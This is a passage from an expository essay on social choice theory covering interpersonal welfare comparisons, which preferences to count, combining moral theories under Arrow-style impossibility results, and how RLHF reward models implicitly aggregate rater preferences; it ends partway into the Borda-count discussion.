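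Gains in welfare are harder to compare between people if welfare is a feeling that only the person who has it can experience than if it consists of things that others can observe. Rawls applied his principle for helping the worst off to *primary goods*, such as income and opportunities, which people can use to pursue many different aims. We can count Megan's and Joe's incomes in the same currency without knowing how much either enjoys spending money.

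Joe might have less money than Megan but better opportunities. To decide who is worse off, we need an *index* that combines these goods into one measure. Allan Gibbard objects in *Disparate Goods and Rawls' Difference Principle* that Rawls gives no adequate directions for constructing one. Gibbard proposes a version of the difference principle that instead uses a partial ranking of people's prospects, which leaves some pairs of people unranked.

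Other social choice theorists examined Rawls's theory. In *Rawls's Theory of Justice*, a paper in Gottinger and Leinfellner's collection, Plott (1978) praises the theory as a great contribution, then presents what his subtitle calls an impossibility result.

Pivato asks why the same index, even a complete one, should apply to two people with very different aims in life. A weight for religious freedom that suits a monk may be wrong for an atheist who cares mostly about his health. If we give them different weights, we again have to decide how the monk's score compares with the atheist's.

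### Comparing whole lives

Harsanyi's impartial observer has to judge whether it is better to be Megan in Acapulco, with Megan's tastes, or Joe in Belize, with Joe's. Such a preference, between combinations of character and circumstances, is called an *extended preference*. Arrow discussed a similar idea under the name "extended sympathy" in the second edition of his book.

If everyone who considered such questions carefully had the same extended preferences, we could use those preferences to put Megan's and Joe's welfare on one scale. But an ambitious person might think it better to be a restless inventor than a contented gardener, while someone else thinks the opposite. Their preferences would produce different scales, and we would have to choose between them or combine them. Rawls's doubt about whether such an observer still has a point of view applies here too.

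D'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) accept that this kind of disagreement can persist. Before using Sen's framework, an observer has to choose comparable scales for everyone, and other people may not accept that choice. For example, the best distribution of income depends on how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. Entirely rational observers can disagree about this, and the framework can't settle it.

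Hammond treats comparisons between people as ethical judgements from the start. He defines a person's welfare as whatever we ought to promote when a decision affects only that person. Comparing people then means preferring some kinds of people to others, such as the healthy to the sick or the educated to the ignorant. He stresses that this doesn't mean neglecting the sick, since the preference represents what society gains by healing them.

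On this account, Robbins was right that comparisons involve values, but that doesn't make them arbitrary. Nor is it a good reason for refusing to make them, since a government choosing between *x* and *y* has to favour either Megan or Joe.

### Rough comparisons

People who can't compare two lives precisely may still be able to compare them roughly. In Pivato's example, Zara and her family and friends are healthy, comfortable and safe, while Juan and his family and friends are suffering in a concentration camp. We don't need to know anything about units of well-being to say that Zara is better off. But if the two lived in similar circumstances and scored about the same on every measure of well-being, it might be impossible to say who was better off.

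Pivato models this with a ranking that can leave some pairs uncompared. It ranks combinations of a psychology and a set of circumstances, so it can include Zara's life, Juan's life, or what Zara's life would be like with a different personality. The ranking has to meet two conditions:

- When two combinations have the same psychology, the ranking follows that person's own preferences.
- For any person in any circumstances, and any second person, there are some circumstances in which the second is at least as well off as the first, and others in which the second is at most as well off.

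The model works whether the gaps in the ranking exist because we don't know the true answer or because there isn't one.

Pivato offers as evidence that people routinely compare their present selves with past and future ones. Someone can say that she was happier at university than at school, even though her personality and tastes have changed since then. Deciding whether to have treatment for depression requires her to compare the person she is with the person she may become. The analogy with comparing different people isn't perfect, because she can remember being her younger self but not being someone else. But it counts against the view that comparisons between different sets of preferences are always meaningless.

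Rough comparisons are sometimes enough to choose between policies. Suppose that if we move from policy *x* to policy *y*, Megan loses 6 units of welfare and Joe gains 3. Total welfare rises only if one of Joe's units is worth more than two of Megan's. If we are confident that it is worth between 0.5 and 1.5 of Megan's, a utilitarian should choose *x*, and more precise measurement wouldn't change the answer. If it could be worth anything from 1 to 5 of Megan's, a utilitarian can't rank the two policies.

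According to Pivato, Sen was the first to suggest using approximate comparisons to produce a partial social ranking. Pivato argues that such comparisons are enough for many public decisions, such as whether to move wealth from the extremely rich to the desperately poor, or whether to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague. They may not be enough to decide whether a city should spend its last million dollars on a library or a swimming pool.

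## Should every preference count as it stands?

Even if a city could compare how much each resident would gain from a library or a swimming pool, it would still have to decide which preferences to count. Some residents might oppose the pool because they believe a false rumour that the water will be unsafe. Others might not want to swim with people of another race. Still others might have learned not to want a pool because they never had the chance to swim.

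Arrow's and Harsanyi's theorems don't settle whether every preference should count as it stands, because they take preferences as given. Arrow's conditions require a rule to accept every profile of individual preferences, whatever people's reasons for them. Harsanyi's axioms require each person's preferences to be consistent, but consistent preferences can still be mistaken or cruel.

### Mistaken preferences

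Suppose Megan has a dangerous infection and refuses penicillin because she wrongly believes she is allergic to it. Her refusal reflects what Harsanyi calls *manifest* preferences, the ones a person's behaviour reveals. In an essay reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), he wanted to count *true* preferences instead, the ones a person would have if they were informed, reasoned carefully and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice.

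Harsanyi insisted that the standard was still the person's own. He thought that when we say someone wants something bad for her, we mean that it conflicts with her own deeper preferences. This is convincing in Megan's case, since she wants to recover and refuses the drug only because of a false belief. But someone else has to work out what she would want without that belief, and Harsanyi admitted that we often lack reliable information about people's true preferences.

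His test is harder to apply to Nick, who knows the risks of smoking and says the pleasure is worth it. An official might claim that Nick would quit in a better state of mind, but this claim may only reflect the official's own view of how to live. The filter is safest when it corrects a specific factual error, because we can then tell the person the truth and ask again.

### Hostile preferences

Suppose a thousand people would each gain 1 unit of welfare from watching Nick's public humiliation, and Nick would lose 500. Humiliating him would raise total welfare by 500 units. Giving the spectators more information wouldn't change that if they already know how much he would suffer.

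Harsanyi excluded preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, even if they are a person's true preferences. He argued that our moral commitments to other people rest on goodwill and sympathy, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person could oblige us to help him hurt another out of malice. In his view, people with such preferences remain members of the moral community, but their hostile preferences don't count towards social utility.

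Excluding malicious preferences lets the moral theorist decide which preferences count, whether or not the people who hold them agree. It also changes one of Harsanyi's premises, strong Pareto. If two outcomes differ only in that one satisfies Joe's malice towards Nick, and nobody prefers the other, strong Pareto favours the outcome that satisfies Joe's malice. Harsanyi therefore has to restrict strong Pareto to the preferences that remain after filtering.

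Harsanyi openly relied on a moral commitment to goodwill, but we can't always use goodwill to decide which preferences to exclude. If a woman wants the man who attacked her to go to prison, her preference could be resentment or a fair demand for justice. To decide which, we need to know what he deserves, and the theory was supposed to help us answer that. Harsanyi recognized this problem. He noted that the philosopher Leonard Nelson had proposed respecting only "legitimate" interests without giving a clear criterion for them, and that a satisfactory theory of legitimate interests would be a major step forward.

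### Preferences about how others fare

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed excluding a broader class of preferences. The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy's *Preference* explains that he distinguished *personal* preferences, about what I do or get, from *external* preferences, about what other people do or get. He thought that treating people as equals meant counting only the personal ones.

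One of his cases, which Matthew DeBell discusses in *Affirmative Action in Higher Education*, was Sweatt, a black applicant the University of Texas law school rejected in the 1940s. If many white Texans wanted black people kept out, counting their preferences could make segregation look like the best policy for society.

Dworkin objected that external preferences lead to double counting. Suppose Joe and Nick equally want the last place at a law school. Megan isn't applying, but wants Nick to have it because of his race. If each preference counts for one, Nick wins two to one, so his interest has in effect counted twice. The same would happen if Megan favoured Nick because she was fond of him, so Dworkin's filter excludes kind preferences as well as hostile ones. Unlike Sen's proposal for Prude and Lewd, the filter doesn't depend on people choosing to set their own preferences aside.

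In practice, judges would have to apply the filter. In *Glosses on Dworkin*, Regan (1978) attributes to Dworkin the suggestion that certain rights protect people against laws that are likely to pass because of external preferences, and objects that this would count against almost every law. Dworkin had defended minimum-wage laws as unlikely to depend on external preferences, but Regan points out that many supporters of such laws aren't affected by them and just want a fairer distribution of income. In a letter about Dworkin's argument, the lawyer Michael Winger similarly argued that the case for welfare programmes, or any form of charity, must rest on external preferences.

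Regan prefers to think of rights as giving extra weight to certain preferences. On this view, we protect free speech because the desire to speak is especially important, whatever the motives of those who would restrict it. This avoids sorting voters' motives, but somebody still has to decide how much weight each preference gets.

It can also be hard to tell personal preferences from external ones. Someone who wants to live on an all-white street has a preference about his own surroundings, but also about where other people live. Dworkin excludes external preferences because of a moral principle of equality, which he presented as part of utilitarianism properly understood. If he is right, the principle determines which preferences to add up, so it can't be a result of adding them up.

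### Wants shaped by what people can get

In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster, in his essay in Sen and Williams, asks why we should judge policies by how well they satisfy people's wants if people adjust their wants to what they can get. He calls wants adjusted in this way *adaptive preferences*. The fox no longer wants the grapes, so if only its wants matter, it loses nothing by going without them.

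Sen and Williams give a more serious example in their introduction. People living under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage or the experience to desire freedom. A government that counts only what people want will give the least to those who have learned not to expect much.

A change of mind can come from learning rather than sour grapes. Elster discusses Sen's example of a farm labourer who earns less than a factory worker but is reluctant to move to the city. Sen observed that this reluctance may not last. If the labourer moves and comes to prefer the city, he may have learned what city life is like, or he may just have resigned himself to it. Elster suggests asking what he would prefer if he went back. If he would prefer the countryside again simply because he was living there, his preference depends on his circumstances, and we have less reason to rely on it.

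Elster also proposes a test that uses only preferences. When someone's options change, the person may become indifferent between two things or stop being indifferent, but shouldn't reverse a strict preference. If the fox preferred raspberries to strawberries, losing the grapes is no reason to prefer strawberries. In another example, a free man would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard. Once inside, he prefers being a guard to being a prisoner, or even to being free.

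To apply these tests, we need to know how people formed their preferences as well as their present rankings. Elster also admits that he can't define an autonomous want. He can list many ways people acquire wants that aren't their own, but he can't be sure that the remaining wants are autonomous. Someone who deliberately trains herself to want only what she can have may still be autonomous.

Even if a preference fails the test, we don't know what the person would have wanted with better options. This is a good reason to offer people more options and ask again rather than let an official guess. Elster considers letting people try different ways of life before they choose, but he warns that someone who spent every other year of childhood in the countryside might be better informed but have less character.

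### Decisions that change tastes

Some decisions change the preferences we would use to evaluate them. Standard economic theory avoids this problem by treating preferences as fixed, as Jacobs (2016) notes in *Accounting for Changing Tastes*. In *Freedom Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, Carl Christian von Weizsäcker compares judging an economy by preferences it has shaped to measuring a table with a rod that changes length with the table.

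*Endogenous changes in tastes* (Yaari, 1977), which also appears as a chapter in Gottinger and Leinfellner's collection, discusses tastes that change as a result of the process we are studying. The subject borders on paternalism, and Yaari cites John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* as well as economists' models of changing tastes.

Elster's main example is the Industrial Revolution. We can illustrate his argument with invented figures for total utility:

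| | Farming society | Early industrial society | Richer industrial society |
|---|---|---|---|
| By people's preferences before industrialisation | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| By people's preferences after industrialisation | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Before industrialisation, people prefer their farming life. Afterwards they would hate to go back, but they want an even richer society and are frustrated that they don't have it. If we use only rankings, the earlier preferences favour the farming society over the early industrial one, and the later preferences favour the reverse. If we add up utilities, we should compare the 10 units of utility people had before with the 6 they have after, and conclude that they shouldn't have industrialised.

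Elster rejects this conclusion. He thinks it can be worth losing some satisfaction if people stop resigning themselves to what they have and form wants of their own. If satisfaction were all that mattered, we could solve social problems by handing out tranquillisers. But he concedes that part of the frustration may have come from unrealistic expectations, which a utilitarian could reasonably ignore.

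When tastes change, a series of apparent improvements can also leave a person much worse off. Elster retells von Weizsäcker's example of someone who craves novelty and always wants more of whichever good he has less of. Suppose he starts with 4 loaves and 12 pints of milk (eight times the quantities in the original). He happily exchanges them for 6 loaves and 4 pints. Milk is now scarcer, so he exchanges again, for 2 loaves and 6 pints. He welcomed both exchanges, but he now has half as much of each good as he started with. In this case, losing the craving would make him freer and better off.

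### Interests and moral opinions

How we should filter preferences also depends on why we are combining them. *Aggregating Moral Preferences* (Adler, 2016) distinguishes combining people's interests from combining their moral views. Suppose Joe would be better off with low taxes but thinks high taxes would be fairer. We should count his interest in low taxes if we want to know how each policy would affect people's welfare, but his support for high taxes if we want to know what people think is right. In Adler's view, preferences should be self-interested to count in the first case and impartial in the second.

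This distinction weakens Regan's objection to Dworkin. Someone who votes for a minimum wage because it is fair isn't asking for her own welfare to count twice. Her preference doesn't belong in a sum of interests, but it is what we should expect from a voter giving an opinion about justice. But a ballot doesn't show whether she is expressing her interests or her opinion about justice. Adler treats voting as a third case, because a good voting rule may have to respect what voters prefer whatever their motives.

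Even carefully filtered moral views still have to be combined. Some philosophers think that moral facts depend on what a group of idealised advisers, rational and well informed, would prefer. Adler asks what follows if the advisers still disagree. He allows the moral ranking to leave some options unranked, but requires it to treat the advisers alike, follow their unanimous preferences and satisfy a version of independence. If the advisers could have any combination of rankings over three or more options, only the Unanimity Rule meets these conditions. It ranks two options only when all the advisers agree. On this account, if even one adviser dissents, there may be no fact about which of two policies is better.

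### Voting as a search for the truth

Combining moral opinions fairly may also be the wrong aim if some of them are true and others false. Mulligan, in *Social Choice or Collective Decision-making*, argues that in most political disagreements, perhaps all, people are searching for the right answer. Friends choosing a restaurant should treat each other's preferences fairly, but doctors choosing a treatment should try to save the patient. A doctor has no grounds for complaint if ignoring their opinion gives the patient the best chance.

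Mulligan gives an example with three doctors. Two junior doctors each have a 70 per cent chance of choosing the right treatment, while a specialist has an 85 per cent chance. If their errors are independent, the best rule weights each doctor's vote in proportion to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is that doctor's probability of being right. The junior doctors get a weight of about 0.85 each and the specialist gets about 1.73, so the specialist outvotes both of them together.

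But the advantage over an ordinary majority vote is tiny. The majority is right when both junior doctors are, which has a probability of 0.49, or when the specialist and exactly one junior doctor are, which has a probability of 0.42 × 0.85 = 0.357. The majority is therefore right 84.7 per cent of the time, against 85 per cent for the specialist alone. If the specialist were right only 84 per cent of the time, the majority would do better. So to justify ignoring the junior doctors, we would need to know very precisely how reliable each doctor is.

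Mulligan applies the same approach to politics. Many people who disagree about climate policy disagree about what is happening to the climate, and scientists are more likely to be right about that. He thinks that people who disagree about abortion also believe there is a correct answer, and that the approach only requires them to share the broad goal of doing what is just.

He may be right about how they see their disagreement, but it doesn't follow that we know whose votes deserve more weight. We can check a doctor's record by seeing which patients recover, but we can't check who has been right about abortion unless we have already decided what the right answer is. Votes may still be evidence on moral questions, but that is a weak argument for giving some people less say.

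Mulligan also accepts that some choices may involve several goods that can't be measured against each other. Suppose a city has $10 million to spend and could either renovate its libraries or start a ballet company. If residents agree to choose whatever makes the city happiest, there is a correct answer, and it could be the ballet even if most people prefer the libraries. If they don't agree on a goal, there may be no correct answer.

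### Is welfare all that matters?

Correcting Megan's mistake about penicillin gives us a better measure of her welfare. Excluding the spectators' pleasure in Nick's humiliation is different, because they really would enjoy it. If we refuse to count that pleasure, we give up *welfarism*, the view that social states should be ranked only by the welfare of the people in them.

Sen and Williams argue that welfarism leaves out too much. Suppose Megan has 8 units of welfare and Joe has 4. Megan may have earned what she has, or she may have stolen some of it from Joe. A welfarist must judge the two situations equally good because the welfare numbers are the same. Utilitarians go further and add the numbers, so the total doesn't even show who has what. Sen and Williams say this view gives people no more importance as individuals than petrol tanks have in a study of national petrol consumption.

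Sen and Williams also question whether desire is a good measure of importance. One could hold that things are valuable only if someone wants them, but that their value doesn't depend on how much they are wanted. Oddly, free speech could then be extremely valuable as long as one person had the faintest wish for it, and become worthless when that wish disappeared. Sen and Williams suggest that some things, such as fair treatment, may matter even to people who don't specifically desire them.

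A welfarist can reply that freedom and fairness are valuable because they make people's lives go better, whether or not people realise it. But then the welfarist can't measure welfare by people's wants alone.

### Recording values instead of preferences

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) is about how artificial intelligence systems and institutions such as companies and governments should represent what people care about. It proposes giving up on repairing preferences, and argues that a preference ordering can't distinguish a lasting value from an addiction or a response to social pressure. If Joe puts his career before his friends, his ranking doesn't show whether he is ambitious or afraid of disappointing his parents.

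They criticise the usual filters because economists must use ideas from outside the preferences to decide, for example, what counts as full information. They would instead use "thick models of value", which record people's values and norms along with the reasons behind them. Such a model might record that Joe values honesty because it makes trust possible, or that he wants to be healthy so he can be there for his children. It could help a system apply his values to new situations, and help people debate their reasons instead of just counting votes.

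The extra information would be useful, but it wouldn't remove the need for judgement. The proposal is meant to leave people free to choose their own values while restricting what can count as a value. So someone has to decide what separates a value from a passing taste. If most people decide, we need a way to combine their opinions. If experts decide, they may exclude values they don't share. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical and has few working examples.

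Defenders of preferences can also reply that people with different values still have to make decisions together. Suppose one group wants to protect free speech because it helps people find the truth, while another wants to restrict abusive speech because it harms people's dignity. Recording their reasons may help them find a compromise, but if they still disagree, they need a rule for choosing a policy. Elster makes a similar point about the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's hope that public discussion would eventually lead to unanimous agreement. Agreement could take a long time, and people have to make decisions in the meantime. They may also agree only because dissenters gave in to pressure to conform.

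This reply doesn't require us to reduce everyone's values to a ranking. A rule that also used people's reasons might avoid Arrow's theorem, as some rules do by comparing people's welfare. But it would still have to weigh one group's concern for truth against the other's concern for dignity.

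## Can moral theories be combined as votes are?

A person deciding alone can face the same problem as a divided group. She may care both how much good an act does and whether it breaks a promise, and these considerations may favour different acts. Peterson's article *Dutilitarianism* (2025) discusses the view that both consequences and duties make acts right or wrong. *Dutilitarians* regard this view as a compromise between utilitarianism and duty-based theories such as Kant's. Peterson treats each of these basic theories as a voter, its ranking of the available acts as a ballot, and the dutilitarian theory as the rule that combines the ballots.

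### Two theories and three acts

Suppose Megan has promised to help Joe move house on Saturday. That morning a food bank asks her to drive its van, because the usual driver is ill and fifty families are waiting for deliveries. She could help Joe, drive the van and phone Joe to warn him, or drive the van without phoning him.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian theory | Drive and phone | Drive without phoning | Help Joe |
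| Duty-based theory | Help Joe | Drive and phone | Drive without phoning |

Peterson's result is Arrow's theorem with theories in place of people. As Seidel (2026) explains in *How to make progress in moral theory?*, when there are at least three acts, no way of combining a finite number of theories (two or more) meets four conditions together. The conditions are ordering, independence, non-dictatorship and *dominance*. Dominance, which corresponds to the Pareto condition, requires the combined theory to rank one act above another if every basic theory does.

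In Megan's case, both theories rank phoning above not phoning, so the combined theory does too. The two theories disagree about how helping Joe compares with each way of driving the van. As in the two-person case of Arrow's theorem, the combined theory can't treat both disagreements as ties, and if it follows one theory on one disagreement, it must follow that theory on all of them.

A dutilitarian who accepts ordering, independence and dominance would therefore either always follow the utilitarian ranking when the two theories conflict, or always follow duty, however bad the consequences. Peterson thinks neither would be a genuine compromise.

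A moral theory's ranking of the options can change with the situation, even if the theory itself doesn't. If Joe had a bad back and nobody else to help him, the utilitarian theory might rank helping him first. So even though theories stay fixed while voters can change their minds, that alone doesn't show that a rule for combining theories needn't cover every profile.

### Leaving a gap in the ranking

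Peterson advises dutilitarians to give up completeness. The combined theory can then rank phoning above not phoning and leave helping Joe unranked against both ways of driving the van.

This gap is different from a tie. Suppose Megan could drive the van, phone Joe and also bring him dinner that evening. Both theories rank this above driving and phoning alone. If helping Joe had tied with driving and phoning, adding the dinner would make driving the better choice. With a gap, driving may still not be better, because the duty-based theory still ranks keeping the promise first.

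Peterson uses the ordering condition to guarantee that every act is either right or wrong. Without it, some acts fall in a grey area, where either there is no settled answer or the act is "a bit of both". He prefers the second description, and he calls the view that an act can be partly right and partly wrong *gradualism*. He had already defended it in *Ethics in the Gray Area* (2023), where he distinguishes it from the ordinary thought that murder is more wrong than speeding, which means only that both are wrong and more is at stake in murder. Peterson applies gradualism to white lies and abortion, and asks whether someone with several partly right options should choose the one that is most right or pick among them at random.

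Degrees of rightness don't avoid the theorem by themselves. If every act had an exact degree of rightness, ranking acts by degree would give a complete and transitive order, so the rule that produced it would have to violate one of the other three conditions. A dutilitarian who wants to keep those conditions therefore needs degrees that sometimes can't be compared, and then there may be no option that is right to the highest degree.

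The combined theory would also have a great many gaps. Suppose it ranked helping Joe exactly equal to driving and phoning. Since phoning is better than not phoning, helping Joe would be better than driving without phoning. The combined theory would then follow duty in one disagreement, so it would have to follow duty in all of them. Other ties lead to the same problem. With two basic theories and the other conditions in place, the combined theory must leave a gap wherever the two disagree. Adler reached a similar conclusion about moral advisers, whose combined ranking covers only what they all agree on.

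This is a serious drawback. The combined theory couldn't imply that Megan should break her promise even if the fifty families would otherwise starve, or that she should keep it even if driving the van would only save the food bank ten minutes. Most people who want a compromise want to weigh duties against consequences. The conditions prevent this because they let the rule use only the order in which each theory ranks two acts.

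### Seidel's objections

Seidel argues that even a theory with a dictator can be a compromise. As the Zelig example showed, a dictator in Arrow's sense need not be someone whom society follows. Arrow's framework records which option ranks first but not why.

Suppose a theory that combines utilitarianism with a theory of duty always agrees with utilitarianism about which acts are right. When the two basic theories disagree, an act must be right because of its consequences. But when they agree, it could be right because of duty. For example, Megan should phone Joe rather than leave him waiting, and the reason could be that she owes him a warning, even though phoning also does more good. Some acts would then be right because of duty and others because of their consequences, as dutilitarianism claims.

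Peterson can't easily dismiss this distinction, because he presents dutilitarianism as a claim about what *makes* acts right. The distinction also helps him keep his theory separate from its rivals. Some philosophers think any moral theory can be rewritten as one that ranks acts by their consequences, for example by counting a broken promise as a bad consequence. If theories that give the same verdicts were the same theory, dutilitarianism might turn out to be a kind of consequentialism.

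Seidel considers replying on Peterson's behalf that the dictator's verdicts match the combined theory's on every possible profile, and that features that necessarily go together may be one feature. Seidel answers that having equal sides and having equal angles are different properties of a triangle, although every Euclidean triangle with one has the other.

He is right that the combined theory is consistent, but it is a weak compromise. Duties would explain some of its verdicts but never change one. If two business partners decide that one of them will win every dispute, they haven't compromised, even if the winner sometimes cites the other's reasons when they agree.

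Seidel's second objection is that utilitarianism and duty ethics are families of theories. The first includes act and rule utilitarianism, and the second includes the theories of Kant and W. D. Ross. We can combine their members in many ways, and each combination is a separate dutilitarian theory. Peterson's theorem shows that each combination that meets ordering, independence and dominance has a dictator. But the dictator could be utilitarian in some combinations and duty-based in others, so dutilitarianism as a family could still be a mixture of the two.

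The logic is correct, but it doesn't help Megan much. She can't act on a whole family of theories, and whichever one she chooses will favor the same side in every conflict.

Seidel's doubts about independence are more damaging. He thinks dutilitarians might do better to drop independence than completeness. Philosophers design moral theories to fit our considered judgements, and those judgements often assess options as a whole. He says many theories violate independence for this reason, especially in population ethics, which concerns how many people there should be and how well off. Peterson disagrees. Arrow's condition concerns how the combined ranking responds to the individual ones, so a theory whose ranking of two acts depends on what else is available violates a different condition. But if other options can matter to a single theory's judgement, we have less reason to insist that they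 can't matter when we combine several theories.

Seidel also questions whether voting is the right model. A fair procedure can justify an election result, whatever it is, but we want a moral theory to be correct. He sees nothing in Arrow's framework to guarantee that a combined theory fits our considered judgements at least as well as the best of its component theories. Mulligan made a similar point about doctors choosing a treatment.

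Even if Peterson's argument worked, it would show only that dutilitarians should be gradualists. Someone who finds gradualism incoherent could conclude instead that dutilitarianism is false. Seidel notes that we can make finer moral judgements in other ways while keeping right and wrong binary. We can separate whether an act was wrong from whether the person deserves blame, or what someone ought to do from what they ought to do given their evidence. For example, Megan might act rightly by driving the van and still show bad character if she didn't care about letting Joe down.

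Peterson replied to his critics in the same journal in 2026. The title of his reply, *The dutilitarian compromise and degrees of rightness*, suggests that he still thinks the two ideas belong together.

### Not knowing which theory is true

A dutilitarian thinks both considerations make acts right. Someone who is *morally uncertain* may think that only one theory is true, but not know which. Suppose Megan thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the utilitarian theory is true and a 60 per cent chance that the duty-based one is.

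The philosopher William MacAskill proposed a voting method for people who are unsure which moral theory is right, when the theories only rank the options. The method gives each option Borda points based on its place in each theory's ranking, then multiplies those points by the person's confidence in that theory.

| | Utilitarian points (40%) | Duty-based points (60%) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
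| Help Joe | 0 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Drive and phone | 2 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Drive without phoning | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |

Megan should drive and phone, although she thinks the duty-based theory is more likely to be true. Neither theory ranks that option last.

On another approach, *My Favourite Theory*, Megan should help Joe. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, describe it as following the theory you are most confident in and using the next only to break ties. This makes one theory a dictator, but that is less objectionable here than in a society. Theories aren't people, so we don't wrong them by ignoring them, and Megan isn't trying to compromise between two truths. A better objection is that the favourite may not be very likely to be true. Someone who gives one theory a 34 per cent chance, and two others 33 per cent each, would follow the first even when doing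 so is wrong according to both of the others.

MacAskill's method shares a weakness of the Borda count, which is that removing one option can change the ranking of the others. If Megan's phone is charged and she rules out driving without phoning, only two options remain. Helping Joe then gets 0.6 points and driving and phoning gets 0.4, so she should help Joe. The option she ruled out was worse than driving and phoning according to both theories, but removing it changed the result.

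MacAskill suggested giving options different weights, so that splitting an option into several versions doesn't earn it extra points. This requires deciding what counts as a version of the same option. Driving with and without a phone call look like two versions of driving, but both theories rank one above the other, so they aren't identical.

The method also ignores how much is at stake. The utilitarian theory gives driving and phoning two more points than helping Joe, whether fifty families would otherwise miss one meal or starve. If Megan could measure the stakes under both theories in the same units, she could multiply each theory's figures by her confidence in that theory and add the results for each option. But one of the theories may provide only a ranking.

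### Theories measured on different scales

Suppose the utilitarian theory assigns 50 units of welfare to driving and phoning, 45 to driving without phoning, and 20 to helping Joe. The duty-based theory only ranks the options, with helping Joe best, driving and phoning second, and driving without phoning worst.

Hedden and Nebel describe two ways to put these theories on the same kind of scale. We can "dumb down" the utilitarian theory by using only its ranking, but this discards the information that the gap between its second and third options is five times the gap between its first and second. Or we can "smart up" the duty-based theory by giving its options numbers, such as Borda points of 2, 1 and 0. But these numbers make the two steps in its ranking equal in size, which the theory doesn't imply.

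The problem can also arise outside moral uncertainty, whenever an overall judgement depends on several dimensions. For example, a person's welfare might consist of pleasure, satisfied desires and the contemplation of beauty. We might be able to say that one pleasure is twice as great as another, but be able to compare only differences in satisfaction for desires, and have only a ranking for beauty.

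The mathematician Anna Khmelnitskaya proved an impossibility theorem about such cases. It concerns dimensions that fall into two or more groups, where we can't compare dimensions in different groups. Within each group, the scale may be of any of seven kinds, from a bare ranking to a scale with a true zero, like mass. Suppose a rule accepts every possible set of figures, always gives a complete and transitive ranking, and also meets these conditions:

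- The ranking of two options depends only on their own figures.
- An option that does better on every dimension is better overall.
- If one option is better than another, it stays better after any sufficiently small change in their figures (*continuity*).
- Changing the scales in any way that preserves their meaningful information leaves the ranking the same, even if we rescale each group differently.

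Then one group settles the whole ranking, and the other dimensions don't count even as tie-breakers.

Megan's case shows why the last condition is restrictive. When she compares helping Joe with driving and phoning, the utilitarian theory favours driving by 30 units. If we use units a thousand times smaller, the difference becomes 30,000. The rule must give the same answer either way, so it can't count a difference of 30 as too small to justify breaking a promise but a difference of 30,000 as large enough.

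Peterson's solution of dropping completeness would avoid this theorem too. Hedden and Nebel agree but think complete rankings are possible for all comparisons of this kind. We could also ask only for the best option, without ranking the rest. That would often be enough for someone who is morally uncertain, but not for judging whether one country is more democratic than another. Hedden and Nebel also suspect that a similar theorem applies to choosing only the best option.

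We could instead drop continuity and give some dimensions absolute priority. Megan could follow the utilitarian figures and consider duty only when they tie, or the reverse. My Favourite Theory works this way. But absolute priority often gives absurd results. For example, David Lewis holds that the laws of nature are the principles of the true system that best balances simplicity and strength, meaning how informative the system is about the world. Always putting simplicity first would leave us with pure logic, while always putting strength first would make every fact a law.

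Hedden and Nebel show that dropping continuity doesn't require giving one whole group of dimensions priority over the other. Suppose we can compare levels in the first group, and gains and losses in the second. We start by comparing options by their lowest figure in the first group. If two options tie on that, we compare their totals in the second group, then their second-lowest figures in the first group, and so on. Each group can then decide between options that don't tie completely in the other. But even the smallest difference in the first group's lowest figure outweighs any difference in the second group's total.

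We could instead try to compare the dimensions directly, as we compare welfare between people. Hedden and Nebel find this less promising. Megan's welfare and Joe's are at least the same kind of thing, whereas it seems nonsensical to ask whether someone has more knowledge than pleasure.

They prefer to reject the condition about rescaling, which they think rests on too narrow a view of measurement. Suppose Megan judges that a gain has to be worth more than 25 of the original units to justify breaking this promise. If the units are made a thousand times smaller, her threshold becomes 25,000 and her verdict stays the same. But if driving the van did a thousand times as much good, her threshold would stay at 25 and the case for driving would be much stronger. The rescaling condition treats both changes alike because it depends only on the numbers.

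Hedden and Nebel don't claim to know where such thresholds should be set, and they suspect that no single method works for every concept. With a threshold of 25, Megan should drive the van, because the gain of 30 exceeds it. Someone who takes promises more seriously might set the threshold at 40 and help Joe move.

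## What voting rule is at work when an AI system is trained on human preferences?

Megan knows that she is combining two moral theories, so she can ask which rule to use. Companies that train AI systems on human judgements also have to combine conflicting views, but they usually use a statistical method that nobody designed as a voting rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes the quantity that such a method minimises as an implicit rule for aggregating preferences. We can work out which rule the most common method uses.

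### From comparisons to a trained system

Developers train language models on human preferences through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, after the models have learned to write by predicting text.

1. *Raters compare outputs.* The system writes two replies to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one.
2. *Developers fit a reward model.* This is a second model that gives every reply a score. Developers adjust it until the scores predict the raters' choices as well as possible.
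3. *They train the system to score well.* Training makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty stops the system from drifting too far from the way it wrote before.

The second step usually relies on the *Bradley–Terry model*. If replies *x* and *y* have scores *r*(*x*) and *r*(*y*), the model gives the probability that a rater prefers *x* as

1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*))))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of two points raises it to 88 per cent. Developers choose the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable, which is the same as minimising the sum, over all comparisons, of log(1 + e^(−(*r*(winner) − *r*(loser)))), where *r* is a response's score.

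The formula gives each reply a single score for everybody. That makes sense if all raters are judging the same quality and sometimes make mistakes, like Condorcet's jurors. But if 60 per cent of raters firmly prefer *x* and 40 per cent firmly prefer *y*, the model treats them like one undecided person who picks *x* six times out of ten. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of this research, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, that the method treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth.

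### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank three replies *a*, *b*, *c*, and the other 40 per cent rank them *b*, *c*, *a*, the same split as among the five friends choosing a holiday. Raters compare all three pairs equally often and always choose the reply they prefer. Each row shows how often a reply wins:

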